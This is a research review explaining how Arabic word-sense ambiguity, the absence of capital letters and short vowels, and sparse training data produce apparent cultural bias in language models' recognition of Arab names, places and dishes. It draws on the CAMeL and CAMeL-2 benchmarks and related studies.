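# Word-sense ambiguity as a source of apparent cultural bias in language models

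## Background: entities, ambiguous words and what "bias" can mean

Language models often recognise Western names, places and dishes in Arabic text more accurately than Arab ones. Part of this difference, which observers tend to take for cultural bias, comes from Arabic spelling. Many Arab names and dishes are spelled exactly like ordinary Arabic words, which is rarely true of Western names written in Arabic letters.

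Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, illustrate the problem with makloube, a Levantine dish of rice, meat and fried vegetables that the cook turns upside down out of the pot. Its name is the Arabic word for "flipped". They told a language model to extract the food dish from the text "My grandma makes the best Makloube. Each bite holds her kitchen's warmth". The model extracted "Makloube" from the English text, but the word for "her kitchen" from the same text in Arabic. When Naous and Xu changed only the dish, from makloube to lasagna, the model answered correctly in both languages.

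The wrong answer makes some sense, because if makloube is read as an adjective, the Arabic text contains no dish, and the kitchen is the closest thing to food in it. Nobody can tell from one answer that the model made this mistake. But the model could find lasagna in Arabic and makloube in English, so the trouble seems to lie with this word in Arabic. A single text proves little. Naous and Xu went on to test thousands of names and dishes, and found differences of up to about 15 percentage points on this kind of task.

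### Terms and tasks

An *entity* is a named or culturally specific thing in a text, such as a person, a town, a football club or a dish. *A Panoramic Survey of Natural Language Processing in the Arab World* (2020) counts brands, products and foods as entities, alongside people and organisations. An entity's *origin* is the culture that people associate with it, so people have to judge it. Naous and Xu hired two native Arabic-speaking students to sort entities into Arab, Western (European and North American), other foreign, and not specific to any culture. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.825, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and discussion settled the disagreements. The *accuracy gap* is the difference in a model's accuracy on the same task between entities of two origins.

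The word "lasagna" enters Arabic by *transliteration*, the spelling of a foreign name by sound in another script. The process is inexact because Arabic has six vowels to English's fifteen and lacks the sounds p and v. *Proper Noun Diacritization for Arabic Wikipedia* (Bondok, Nassar and colleagues, 2025) lists three basic Arabic spellings of "plastic". The result is usually a string of letters with no other meaning in Arabic, but "Ben" can be spelled the same as the Arabic for "son of", and the same letters also spell a word for coffee. "Yvonne" can be spelled the same as "iPhone". Naous and Xu consider such overlaps rare, though they did not test how models handle them.

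Makloube is in the opposite position. One written form serves as the name of the dish and as an adjective. This is a *word-sense collision*, and an entity whose written form has one is an *ambiguous entity*. (Naous and Xu write "polysemous", the linguists' term for a word with several senses.)

Spelling matters so much because of how text reaches the model. A component called the tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a number from a fixed list. Younes (2025), in *DeformAr*, a doctoral thesis on entity recognition in Arabic and English, describes a common method that keeps frequent words whole and breaks rarer ones into pieces. The Arabic model that Younes studied has a list of about 64,000 tokens. The number depends only on spelling, so makloube the dish and makloube the adjective are initially identical to the model.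 Its later layers then adjust each token's representation based on the surrounding words, so the model can still tell the two senses apart, but only from context.

Most of the evidence on accuracy gaps comes from two tasks. One is *named entity recognition* (NER), in which a system marks which words in a text are entities and of what type. *A Survey on Arabic Named Entity Recognition* (Qu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes one standard output as a list of each entity's start position, end position and type, such as person or location. Under strict scoring, a marked entity counts as correct only if both boundaries and the type are right. The usual score, F1, combines precision (the share of the system's marks that are right) with recall (the share of real entities it finds).

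In *extractive question answering*, the model receives a text and must copy the answer out of it. The makloube test is an example, and it requires little knowledge of the world. Someone who had never heard of makloube could guess from the grandmother's cooking that it is a food, as long as they read the word as a noun.

### What Arabic writing leaves out

Arabic has no capital letters, which in English help distinguish the name "Mark" from the word "mark". Qu and colleagues count this lack among the main obstacles to NER in Arabic. A list of known names is a poor substitute, because a word on the list may not be used as a name in a given sentence.

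Naous and Xu tried to measure how much more the uses of names vary in Arabic than in English. For each language, they took the 100 most frequent names, the 100 most frequent foods and the 100 most frequent locations in a large collection of web text, sampled 1,000 sentences for each, and used software to label the words' parts of speech. They summarised the results as entropy, which is zero when a word always has the same grammatical role and rises as its roles become more mixed. For names, the entropy was 0.104 bits in English with capitals, 0.267 in English without them, and 0.799 in Arabic. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the two languages were labelled with different software. Even so, removing capitals from English closes less than a quarter of the gap with Arabic. Most of the gap must have another cause, most likely that the words used as Arab names are also very often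 used as adjectives and verbs.

The other feature is that Arabic writing usually omits short vowels. Long vowels have their own letters, but short vowels are small marks above or below the letters, and writers normally leave them out except in the Quran and educational texts for children. *Arabic Diacritics in the Wild* (2024) reports that only around 1–2% of words in news text carry any mark. Proper nouns are usually unmarked too, as were 99.45% of the entries in the dataset that Bondok and colleagues drew from Arabic Wikipedia. The same four letters therefore spell both Oman, the country, and Amman, the capital of Jordan. *ANER* (2023), a paper on an Arabic entity recogniser, reports that a standard analysis program produces an average of twelve possible analyses for a single written word.

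Educated readers infer missing vowels from grammar and context, and models can do something similar. Qu and colleagues note that models pretrained on large amounts of Arabic text have eased the vowel problem. Some entities would remain ambiguous even with vowel marks. The marks would distinguish Oman from Amman, which sound different, but not the dish *maqluba* from the adjective, which is pronounced the same way and would carry the same marks.

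Transliterated names avoid some of this ambiguity. As Bondok and colleagues explain, Arabic spellings of foreign names often use the long-vowel letters to show a vowel's quality, whatever its length. The Arabic word for lasagna, for example, contains the letter for long *a* three times. Readers therefore have fewer vowels to supply, and the extra letters probably also make an accidental match with an ordinary Arabic word less likely.

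### Four causes of a gap between origins

A difference in how a model treats Arab and Western entities, such as an accuracy gap, can arise in at least four ways. These are easy to confuse because the model's output may look the same in each case.

*Intended bias* is favouritism that developers build into a model on purpose. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qatar Computing Research Institute further trained an existing image generator, with the stated aim of shifting it towards Arabic and Islamic culture. The team produced more than 23,000 search terms for landmarks, clothing, ceremonies and daily life, collected over two million images, and trained the model on roughly 480,000 of them with captions. The term "intended bias" is not necessarily a criticism, since a user in Doha may well want pictures that look like Doha. The Fanar team was also pushing the model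 towards the local culture, the opposite direction to the gap that Naous and Xu investigated.

*Favouritism* is any learned preference for entities of one origin, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers look for it with *text infilling*, in which they leave a blank in a sentence and compare how probable the model finds different words there. An example in the slides that Naous and Xu prepared for their paper is "My grandma is Arab, for dinner she always makes us", followed by a blank, with lasagna and the Gulf rice dish majboos as the candidates. Unlike the makloube test, where the model only had to find a dish already in the text, this test measures which dish the model finds more probable. A higher probability for lasagna suggests that a pattern learned from the training text overrides the plain cue that the grandmother is Arab.

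Such a habit is different from a lack of knowledge. Abbas and colleagues separate "knowledge" from "preference" in image generation. A generator may be able to draw a woman in a hijab but rarely do so unless the user explicitly asks for one, because its defaults follow the majority patterns in its training data.

Sometimes a model has been trained on too little text about an entity. Abbas and colleagues report that Arabic makes up about 0.5% of web content, compared with roughly 46% for English, so a village or a home-cooked dish may hardly appear in Arabic text. Naous and Xu found that models could do poorly on Arab entities that occurred fewer than ten times in mC4, a public collection of web text. The weakness was clearest for names and foods in Arabic, and accuracy improved gradually as the entities became more frequent. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*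 (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which covers other tasks, also connects models' limited knowledge of less prevalent cultures with the uneven presence of those cultures in training text.

Al-Hamraa is a place name and also the Arabic for "red". The string is common, but many of its occurrences refer to the colour and teach the model nothing about the place. Beirut is also an Arab place, but its name comes from Phoenician and has no other meaning in Arabic. If a model does worse on Al-Hamraa than on Beirut, bias against Arab places is a poor explanation. Naous and Xu describe a "perceived bias" towards Western entities in this context, and the term is useful for any difference that looks like favouritism but has another cause.

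More training text should help with rare entities, but it may do little for a collision between a name and an ordinary word, because it also adds more uses of the word. Both problems can affect the same entity. Djedida is a village whose name means "new", so the string is very common in Arabic text even if hardly anyone writes about the village. Counting the string would therefore greatly overstate how much text is about the village.

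Naous and Xu measured the answers that models gave and the probabilities they assigned. They used mC4 as a stand-in for the training corpora of the leading multilingual models, which are not public, and they did not examine what any developer wanted. "Not deliberate" is therefore an inference about cause, drawn from the pattern of errors, and it leaves open whether an unintended gap should still count as bias. The inference is strong for collisions, because a developer who wished to favour the West would have little reason to spare Beirut and penalise Al-Hamraa, or to let the preference shrink when the same text appears in English. It is much weaker for the lasagna sentence, since deliberate tuning and careless data collection could produce the same probabilities.

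## The accuracy gap between Arab and Western entities

Researchers measured the accuracy gap in Arabic before anyone compared it with English. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) built the CAMeL benchmark in *Having Beer after Prayer?*. It contains 20,368 Arab and Western entities and 628 sentences based on Arabic posts on Twitter (now X), with a blank in place of the entity. To test NER, they filled the blanks with random Arab entities, then with random Western ones, and scored how well models marked the names of people and places. Most models did better on the Western entities. The difference reached 20 F1 points for locations and was around 5 points for people's names.

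Naous and colleagues described this result as cultural unfairness, but everything in CAMeL was in Arabic, so nobody could tell whether the models had trouble with Arab entities themselves or with how they are written in Arabic.

### The CAMeL-2 benchmark

Naous and Xu built CAMeL-2 to test the same entities in Arabic and English. It contains 58,086 entities and 367 texts with a blank, all in both languages. The entities are authors, drinks, dishes, locations, first names, places of worship and football clubs.

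About a third of the entities came from CAMeL, whose creators had collected them from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from web text. They searched the web text for phrases such as "sister named" and collected the words that followed. For CAMeL-2, Naous and Xu added the titles of Wikipedia articles in categories such as "Syrian cuisine" and "Irish cuisine", removing those that did not fit, such as articles about chefs. They also took Arab place names from OpenStreetMap, a public map database. These sources already had English versions of 88% of the entities. For the rest, Naous and Xu searched the web for the usual English spelling. They spelled the name of one Tunisian football club "Mdhilla" rather than "Mzilla" because Tunisians write it that way.

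The 250 texts from CAMeL are short and refer openly to Arab culture. One is about a visit to "the Arab city of" somewhere. Naous and Xu used these texts for NER and text infilling. For extractive question answering, they searched X for posts about Arab entities and collected 117 longer texts, which give fewer hints. In one, a Sheikh Bahaa receives a delegation from the people of some place, hears about their problems and promises to solve them. Naous and Xu translated all the texts into English by hand.

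In each test, an entity filled the blank in a text, and the model had to extract the location, the dish or whichever type of entity it was. Each entity was tested in about 15 Arabic texts and the same texts in English. The tests covered 1,000 random Arab and 1,000 random Western entities of each type, or all of them where there were fewer.

Arab and Western entities appear in the same sentences, so differences in sentence difficulty cannot explain an accuracy gap between them. However, the sentences come from posts about Arab entities and may suit one origin better than the other. For example, a delegation from Denver would be unlikely to visit Sheikh Bahaa. This mismatch could make a model less likely to give Denver as the answer, or it could make Denver easier to identify.

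Each question asks only for the entity in the blank, so the task measures recognition, not a choice between an Arab and a Western candidate. A learned preference could still affect the score, for instance if a model had learned to associate mentions of cities with Western names, but accuracy alone would not reveal it. In text infilling, models do show some Western preference that ambiguity does not explain.

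### Scores by entity type

Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, extracted 95.59% of Western locations from the Arabic texts but only 80.66% of Arab ones. From the English texts, it extracted 99.89% of Western locations and 98.58% of Arab ones. The gap was 14.93 percentage points in Arabic and 1.31 in English.

Naous and Xu trained XLM-R, an older multilingual model, further to do NER. In Arabic, it scored 64.07 F1 on Arab locations and 91.32 on Western ones, a gap of 27.25 points. In English, the gap was 6.17 points.

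The table gives the gaps that Naous and Xu found for four models. The first three models answered questions, and their gaps are in percentage points of accuracy, while XLM-R's are in F1 points. A positive number means the model did better on Western entities than on Arab ones.

| Entity type | Llama 3.3, Arabic | Llama 3.3, English | Aya-23, Arabic | Aya-23, English | AceGPT-v2, Arabic | AceGPT-v2, English | XLM-R, Arabic | XLM-R, English |
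|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 14.9 | 1.3 | 10.5 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 1.1 | 27.3 | 6.2 |
| Female first names | 14.0 | −0.7 | 8.5 | −3.9 | 11.1 | −0.8 | 20.4 | −1.5 |
| Male first names | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | −0.1 | 4.9 | −0.9 |
| Football clubs | 10.4 | 3.3 | 6.0 | −4.0 | −5.9 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dishes | 0.6 | 2.4 | −3.0 | 8.1 | −9.1 | 2.1 | 9.8 | −1.1 |
| Drinks | −4.5 | −1.4 | 12.8 | −0.4 | −7.6 | −2.6 | 9.8 | −2.3 |
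| Authors | −2.3 | 0.2 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −6.6 | 6.9 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Places of worship | 0.5 | −0.8 | −3.1 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

(For XLM-R's drinks in English, the published gap of −3.29 is a misprint, since the two scores differ by 2.29.)

In Arabic, all four models did much better on Western locations and Western women's names than on Arab ones. The same was true of ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic and had a location gap of 28.85 F1 points. A model can evidently have this gap without learning from English text.

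The other types are less uniform. Naous and Xu write that models are consistently better at recognising Western entities in Arabic, which fits XLM-R well but Llama only partly. Llama's gap was below one point for men's names, dishes and places of worship, and it did better on Arab authors and drinks than on Western ones. AceGPT-v2, a Llama 3 model that its developers trained further on Arabic, did better on Arab entities than on Western ones in four of the eight rows, with a difference of 9.10 points for dishes.

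The accuracy gap appears for cities and women's names but not for authors or, in most of these models, dishes. A general preference for the West would not predict this pattern, though a narrower preference, such as one for Western cities alone, remains possible.

Makloube is a dish whose name has another meaning, yet Llama extracted nearly the same share of Arab dishes (84.08%) as Western ones (84.71%) in Arabic. If such collisions cause errors on some Arab dishes, other Arab dishes must be easy enough to make up for them, so an average over all dishes can hide the problem.

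The results for people are more suggestive of ambiguity. In Arabic, Llama extracted 92.62% of Arab authors, whom the benchmark lists by full name, but only 63.38% of Arab women's first names. Ambiguity could explain the gap, because a first name may also be an ordinary adjective, while a full name rarely forms an ordinary phrase. But a longer name is also easier to recognise as a name, whatever its parts mean.

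Llama extracted 75.45% of Arab men's names but had much more trouble with Arab women's names, and it is not clear why. Arabic verbs change with gender, so the two groups needed differently worded texts. The wording alone cannot be the cause, since Llama extracted 77.39% of Western women's names from the texts written for women.

More training on Arabic may help with some entity types. Naous and Xu suggest that it improved AceGPT-v2 and Aya-23 on Arab dishes and places of worship. The scores support this only for AceGPT-v2 on dishes, where it extracted 88.57% of the Arab ones, about 4 points more than Llama. AceGPT-v2 did better on Arab dishes than on Western ones, but this was due just as much to its score on Western dishes, which was about 5 points lower than Llama's. Its gap between Arab and Western locations was still 11.37 points.

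Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because Naous and Xu report averages without margins of error. Drinks are the least reliable entity type. The benchmark has only 255 of them, and the gap in Arabic ranges from 7.55 points in favour of Arab drinks (AceGPT-v2) to 12.80 in favour of Western ones (Aya-23).

The location gap is large in every model, but the two lists of places were compiled differently. CAMeL had 11,436 Western locations and only 1,061 Arab ones, all from Wikidata's class for cities. To make up the shortfall, Naous and Xu added villages, suburbs and neighbourhoods in Arab countries from OpenStreetMap, which brought the Arab total to 23,765. They added no such places for the West, so a random Arab location in the test is probably more obscure than a random Western one. They also discarded OpenStreetMap names of more than one word, because most of these repeated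 terms such as "valley" or "spring". Those terms would have identified the names as places.

Both choices probably widened the gap, but they did not create it. Naous and colleagues had already found a gap of up to 20 F1 points when both lists contained only cities. Llama also made few errors on the same villages and suburbs in English.

Naous and Xu published these scores in April 2025, and there seem to be none for 2026 models on the Arabic extraction task. Researchers have since tested models on related questions:

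- Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, used the same kind of extraction task in nine Asian languages, but not in Arabic.
- Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, used the original CAMeL to measure which entities models prefer in a blank.
- *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) used 378 culturally neutral prompts from CAMeL to see which cultures GPT-4o's answers leaned towards.
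- *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports results on five other benchmarks of Arabic culture, which cover knowledge, commonsense reasoning, dialect and style.

None of this shows how large the gap is in current models.

### Comparing Arabic with English

Llama's accuracy fell by 4.30 points on Western locations and 17.92 points on Arab locations when the text was in Arabic instead of English. The additional drop for Arab locations, 13.62 points, equals the accuracy gap between Western and Arab locations in Arabic minus the same gap in English. This subtraction gives 14.73 points for women's names and 7.18 for football clubs.

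The subtraction removes any loss of accuracy from working in Arabic that is equal for both origins. Such losses are common. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it tested answered the same medical questions less accurately in Arabic than in English. The subtraction also removes the effect of a place's obscurity if that effect is the same in both languages.

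Not all of the 13.62 points should be attributed to ambiguity, partly because Llama's almost perfect English scores leave very little room for a gap. In Arabic, Llama failed on 19.34% of tests with Arab locations and 4.41% of those with Western ones, or about four times as often. In English, it failed on 1.42% and 0.11%, or about thirteen times as often, so the relative disparity was larger in English. The exact English ratio means little, since 0.11% is only around 16 errors in some 15,000 tests, but the conclusion depends heavily on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of error rates. AceGPT-v2 failed about twice as often on Arab locations as on Western ones in both languages.

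Scores near the maximum in English cannot account for the whole change between the two languages. Aya-23, a multilingual model from Cohere, had much lower English scores, between about 73% and 93%, but its location gap still fell from 10.51 points in Arabic to 2.56 in English. The ratio of its error rates also fell, from 2.2 to 1.4. For women's names, a Western lead of 8.52 points in Arabic became an Arab lead of 3.94 points in English.

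For some entity types, switching from Arabic to English instead shifted the advantage from Arab to Western entities. Aya-23 did slightly better on Arab dishes in Arabic but 8.12 points better on Western dishes in English. AceGPT-v2 did 6.57 points better on Arab authors in Arabic and 6.89 points better on Western authors in English. Collisions between Arabic words cannot cause a gap in English text. A more likely explanation is that these models learned more about Arab dishes and authors from Arabic text, and more about Western ones from English text.

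Switching from Arabic to English changes several things at once, including the training data involved and how the tokenizer splits words. It also changes which names are transliterated, so an Arab name such as "Makloube" becomes the foreign word in the sentence. In English, the name no longer collides with an ordinary Arabic word, but it also has a capital letter and an unfamiliar spelling that could help the model recognize it. Better accuracy in English therefore doesn't show which of these changes helped.

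In the Arabic test, Naous and Xu gave Llama, Aya-23 and AceGPT-v2 the text in Arabic but the instructions in English. This probably affected accuracy on both Arab and Western entities, though nobody has checked whether the effect was equal.

The comparison is weaker still for XLM-R because Naous and Xu had to train separate versions for the two languages. For people and locations, they used separate hand-labelled collections of Arabic and English text. No such collections covered the other entity types, so they labelled Wikipedia sentences automatically, which gave them 6,908 Arabic training examples for food and drink and 27,635 English ones. On held-out Wikipedia sentences, the Arabic version scored 77.32 F1 on food and drink, and the English version scored 90.47.

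Differences between the languages may add to the gap. Younes compared Arabic and English NER models and found that the Arabic model's representations of different entity types and entity boundaries overlapped more. A weaker recogniser may fail first on names that lack clear cues, which would widen the gap in Arabic even if the training data favoured neither Arab nor Western names.

A cleaner test of ambiguity would keep the language fixed and compare Arab entities whose names are also ordinary Arabic words with Arab entities whose names are not.

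## Arab entities that are also ordinary Arabic words

The Arabic word مطروحة (*matrooha*) means "proposed" and is also the name of a place. Naous and Xu illustrate the two senses with the sentences "The issue is proposed for discussion" and "My grandma lives in Matrooha". Both senses are spelled the same, so a model can distinguish them only by the surrounding words.

In the first sentence, the feminine ending of *matrooha* matches the Arabic word for "issue", which suggests that it describes the issue. The phrase "for discussion" supports this reading. In the second sentence, the ending could mislead because "grandma" is also feminine, but the verb "lives" and the preposition "in" just before the name indicate a place.

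Other texts contain weaker clues. In the benchmark's text about Sheikh Bahaa, the name Djedida comes right after the word for "people", giving "people of Djedida". Arabic needs no separate word for "of" here, and its adjectives follow their nouns, so a model could take the same words to mean something like "new people". The rest of the text is consistent with Djedida being a village but does not rule out the other reading.

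The question helps the models a little. Naous and Xu asked them to extract the location from the text and reply only with its name, which implies that there is one. But a model that has read the only place name as an adjective has to answer with something else, as probably happened with makloube. NER models get no hint that the text contains a location.

A model may also favour whichever sense was more common in its training data. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on the English words "may" and "must", each of which has two kinds of meaning ("you may go" gives permission, while "it may rain" is a guess). The larger models trained on general text did better on the more common sense of each word and tended to prefer it. They also improved substantially with more context. An English modal verb is very different from the name of an Arabic village, but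 the same preference would make a model less likely to read "Matrooha" as the village, since "proposed" is almost certainly the more common sense.

Grammar can resolve much of the ambiguity in Arabic. *Lemmatization as a Classification Task* (2025) reports that an analysis program produced an average of 15 possible analyses per word, and that ranking these by context and keeping only the best reduced the average to 1.3. Some of the remaining ambiguity was between nouns. For one word, the program correctly ruled out a verb but could not choose between "contract", "necklace" and "complexes". Matrooha should be one of the easier cases, because it can be an adjective or a place name, and these behave differently in a sentence. A village name that is also an ordinary noun would be harder to distinguish.

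### Accuracy and frequency

One would expect a model to recognise a place more easily the more often the name appears in its training data. Naous and Xu checked this by counting how often each Arab entity occurred in mC4, a web collection that stands in for the models' undisclosed training data. They grouped the entities by number of matches, with each group covering roughly a tenfold range, and calculated the accuracy of Llama 3.3, Aya-23 and Qwen 2.5 (a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba) in each group.

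The models were most accurate on entities with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 matches. Accuracy was lower for entities with fewer than ten matches, as one would expect, but also for those with more than a million. The drop above a million was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

The Arabic part of mC4 has 960 million lines, so a string with a million matches appears about once in every thousand lines. Few villages are likely to be mentioned that often. Naous and Xu found that many of the entities in this group are also Arabic words with other meanings. The count is a *string frequency*, which covers every use of the written form, so Djedida's matches are probably mostly the adjective "new".

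Developers of mapping software ran into this problem long before language models. *Geocoding multilingual texts*, which describes a system for finding place names in text, lists towns called And in Iran, To in Ghana and Be in India. Counting the word "and" in English text would not show how often the Iranian town is mentioned. The system's developers compiled a list of 5,489 place names to treat with suspicion, partly by checking which names were common in lowercase in a large corpus. That check is impossible in Arabic, which has no lowercase.

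Frequent words also tend to have more senses. *Inducing and Embedding Senses with Scaled Gumbel Softmax* (2018) reports that a model that learns word senses from text found more senses for frequent words, except for the most frequent ones. Because frequency and ambiguity tend to rise together, the frequency curve alone cannot show which of them lowers accuracy. Frequency is unlikely to be the cause, though, because accuracy rises with frequency over most of the range.

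A large count can also hide a shortage of text about the place. Suppose the string for Djedida occurs five million times. If one occurrence in a thousand refers to the village, the corpus mentions it 5,000 times, which would normally be plenty, but the adjective outnumbers those mentions by 999 to one. If only one in a million does, the corpus mentions the village five times, so it is a rare entity despite the same string count. Naous and Xu also used a string-search program and mention no check for word boundaries, so the program may have inflated the counts by including short names found inside longer words.

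Naous and Xu found a similar pattern in text infilling. They compared the probability of each Arab entity with those of 30 Western ones in five sentences about Arab culture. For every type of entity they tested in Arabic, models preferred the Western entities most often when the Arab entity was extremely frequent. In English, this pattern appeared only for locations and people's names. One example is the Arab woman's name Asia, which in English is spelled like the continent, so a capital letter doesn't distinguish the two. Most Arab names lose their second meaning in English, but "Asia" still has one, which suggests that the ambiguity matters more than the language.

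### Part-of-speech entropy

The entropy figures given earlier for names come from a comparison of grammatical roles that also covered foods and locations. For the 100 most frequent entities of each type, Naous and Xu sorted the roles into nouns, adjectives, verbs and everything else, and calculated the entropy in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of occurrences with role *i*. An even split between nouns and adjectives gives 1 bit, and an even split across all four groups gives the maximum of 2 bits.

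| Entity type | Arabic | English without capitals | English with capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.799 | 0.267 | 0.104 |
| Foods | 0.689 | 0.147 | 0.127 |
| Locations | 0.896 | 0.674 | 0.354 |

It is easier to interpret these numbers as shares. If there were only two roles, 0.799 bits would mean that about 24% of occurrences fell outside the main role. The equivalent would be about 5% for names in English without capitals and just over 1% with them. (With more than two roles, these shares would be somewhat smaller.)

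Capital letters matter much more for locations than for names or foods. Removing them from English closes about 59% of the gap with Arabic for locations, 23% for names and only 4% for foods. English has many place names, like Reading and Nice, that are hard to tell from ordinary words without a capital. So the gap for locations exists partly because Arabic place names are more often ordinary words and partly because Arabic has no capitals to distinguish them.

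The entropy treats all nouns alike, so a village called "Spring" would add nothing to it if the word was always a noun, even if it nearly always meant water. It also combines the occurrences of all 100 entities, so a few names that are nearly always adjectives could have the same effect as many that are occasionally adjectives. It describes the words in the corpus and doesn't measure the mistakes that models make with them.

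### The dictionary test

Naous and Xu examined the link between ambiguity and mistakes by comparing places in Arab countries whose names are also ordinary Arabic words, like Al-Hamraa, with those whose names are not, like Beirut. Both kinds appeared in the same Arabic texts.

The analysis covered the 100 locations in each of the 22 Arab League countries whose names had the highest string frequency in mC4. A name counted as ambiguous if it matched a word with several meanings in Almaany, an online Arabic dictionary. The comparison group was the 100 most frequent locations in each of 20 Western countries, or all of a country's locations if the benchmark had fewer than 100.

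Most of the largest models extracted close to 90% of the Arab locations with unambiguous names but barely 70% of those whose names are also ordinary words. Llama 3.3 extracted around 90% of the Western locations in every country.

The best evidence that ambiguity causes much of the accuracy gap is that the models were about as accurate on unambiguous Arab places as Llama was on Western places. If they simply had trouble with Arab places, they should have had trouble with the unambiguous ones too. Naous and Xu report these results mostly as charts, though, so there could still be a difference of a few points.

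Llama was also less accurate for countries with a larger share of ambiguous names, scoring only 40–60% in the worst-affected countries. XLM-R and ARBERT showed the same trend in named entity recognition. The problem largely disappeared when Llama worked on the same places in English.

Llama did best on Arab countries with few ambiguous names, such as Comoros, an island country off East Africa. Its place names come from Comorian, a Niger-Congo language unrelated to Arabic. They rarely match an Arabic word when spelled in Arabic letters, so they behave much like Western names. Comoros is also small and probably gets little attention on the Arabic web, so Llama should have done badly there if obscurity were the main problem.

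Comoros is less useful for ruling out favouritism. Its place names don't sound Arabic, so a model prejudiced against Arabic-sounding names would also do well on them. The same is true of many names in Somalia and Djibouti. Naous and Xu combined the places of all 22 countries when they compared ambiguous with unambiguous names. The unambiguous group must therefore contain a large share of names from other languages. Beirut is a better test because its name is unambiguous but strongly associated with Arab culture. Comparing ambiguous and unambiguous places within Lebanon would be more convincing than comparing Comoros with a country that has many ambiguous names.

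### Larger and newer models

Naous and Xu ran the dictionary test on models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size for both kinds of location, but even the largest models did worse on the ambiguous ones.

All these models date from 2024, and newer ones are much better at choosing between word senses, at least in English. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on picking a word's meaning in a sentence from a list of dictionary senses. The best scored 95.6%, and several others scored nearly as high. On 400 similar questions in an earlier study, GPT-4o scored 82.5 and a human expert 91.25.

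Current models may therefore handle Matrooha much better than Llama 3.3 did. But the English test is easier than extraction because it gives the model all the possible senses and the model only has to choose one. In extraction, the model isn't told that *matrooha* might be a place. The name of a small village is also a very rare sense for a common word. *Inspicio* (2026), which reviews research on language models and word senses, concludes that accuracy rises strongly with size but that even the strongest systems make mistakes on rare or subtle senses.

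### Other differences between the places

The dictionary test is observational. Naous and Xu did not randomly assign ambiguous names to places, so villages called "new" or "red" may differ from cities with ancient names in other ways that affect accuracy.

One such difference comes from how the places were chosen. A village called "new" can reach the top 100 in its country because people write the word "new", whereas a city with an unambiguous name can get there only if people write about it a lot. The ambiguous places in the test are therefore probably more obscure than the unambiguous ones, which may explain some of the 20-point difference.

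Llama succeeds with the same places in English, so obscurity probably doesn't explain all of its errors in Arabic. But capital letters, which Arabic lacks, might help most with places absent from a model's training data. Obscurity could therefore lower accuracy in Arabic and do little harm in English, even for places whose names are not also ordinary words.

People have trouble with obscure Arabic place names too. For *Konooz* (Jarrar, Hamad and Khalilia, 2025), trained annotators marked entities in 16 varieties of Arabic. They often failed to recognise local landmarks and places, and had to look them up or ask native speakers, but found people's names much easier. One difficult place was the town of Jisr al-Zarqa. The annotators may have had trouble with it because it is little known outside its region, because its name begins with the ordinary word for "bridge" and is easy to mistake for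 something else, or for both reasons.

Training data can also create differences between countries. Jarrar and colleagues found that an NER model trained on ANERCorp, a collection of Arabic news, scored 66 F1 on Egyptian Arabic but 36 on Algerian. They suggest this is because the collection contains more news about Egypt. Naous and Xu trained their own NER models on ANERCorp to recognise locations, so some of the differences between countries in those models' results may not be caused by ambiguity. This doesn't apply to Llama, which they did not train on ANERCorp.

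Arabic entity recognition also has more general weaknesses. Younes points out in a thesis that AraBERT, an Arabic model, scored 84.2 F1 on named entity recognition, while its English counterpart BERT scored above 92.4, even though AraBERT was trained on more text. Younes suggests tokenisation, dataset quality and inconsistent labels as possible causes, and warns that studying them one at a time can hide how they interact.

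The dictionary is also a crude measure of ambiguity, because it lists a word's meanings but not how often people use each one. A place whose name has an obscure literary meaning counts as ambiguous, just like one whose name means "new", though the literary meaning would hardly ever confuse a model. Mixing the two kinds of name probably makes the average effect look smaller than it is for names that are also common words.

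This could help explain the worst-hit countries, which score only 40–60%. If large models extract nearly 70% of ambiguous locations on average, even a country where every name was ambiguous should score nearly 70%. The share of names with a dictionary entry therefore cannot account for such low scores by itself. The ordinary meanings of these countries' place names may be unusually common, the places may be unusually obscure, or something else may be lowering the scores.

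Not every failure on an Arab entity is due to an ambiguous name, since models also do badly on entities that rarely appear in their training data. A fair comparison would need places with ambiguous and unambiguous names that people write about equally often, which requires counting only the uses of each name that refer to the place.

Ambiguity probably explains a large part of the original location gap, but not all of it. In the random sample of locations, Llama's accuracy in Arabic was 14.9 points lower for Arab places than for Western ones. If ambiguity lowers accuracy by about 20 points and the two groups don't otherwise differ, about three quarters of the Arab places in the sample would have to be ambiguous to produce this gap. Naous and Xu don't report the actual share, but it is probably lower than among the most frequent places, since picking places by string frequency favours ordinary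 words. The many little-known villages among the Arab places are a likely source of the rest of the gap.

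## Collisions with words from other languages in the same script

The string شهر means "month" in Arabic and "city" in Persian. A tokenizer does not record which language a text is in, so a model trained on both languages starts with the same representation for the two words and learns that representation from both Arabic and Persian texts.

The name of an Arab town or dish may have no other meaning in Arabic but still match a common word in Persian or Urdu. Such a collision should be easier to resolve than one within Arabic, because the rest of the sentence shows that the text is Arabic.

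### Frequency in Persian, Urdu and other languages

Naous and Xu looked for this effect by counting how often each Arab entity's name occurs in the Persian, Urdu, Pashto, Kurdish and Tajik parts of mC4 combined. They compared these totals with the models' results on Arab locations, names and foods. The more often a string occurred in the other languages, the less accurately models extracted the entity from Arabic text, and the more often they preferred Western entities in text infilling. Accuracy fell most clearly for locations and foods and was more stable for personal names.

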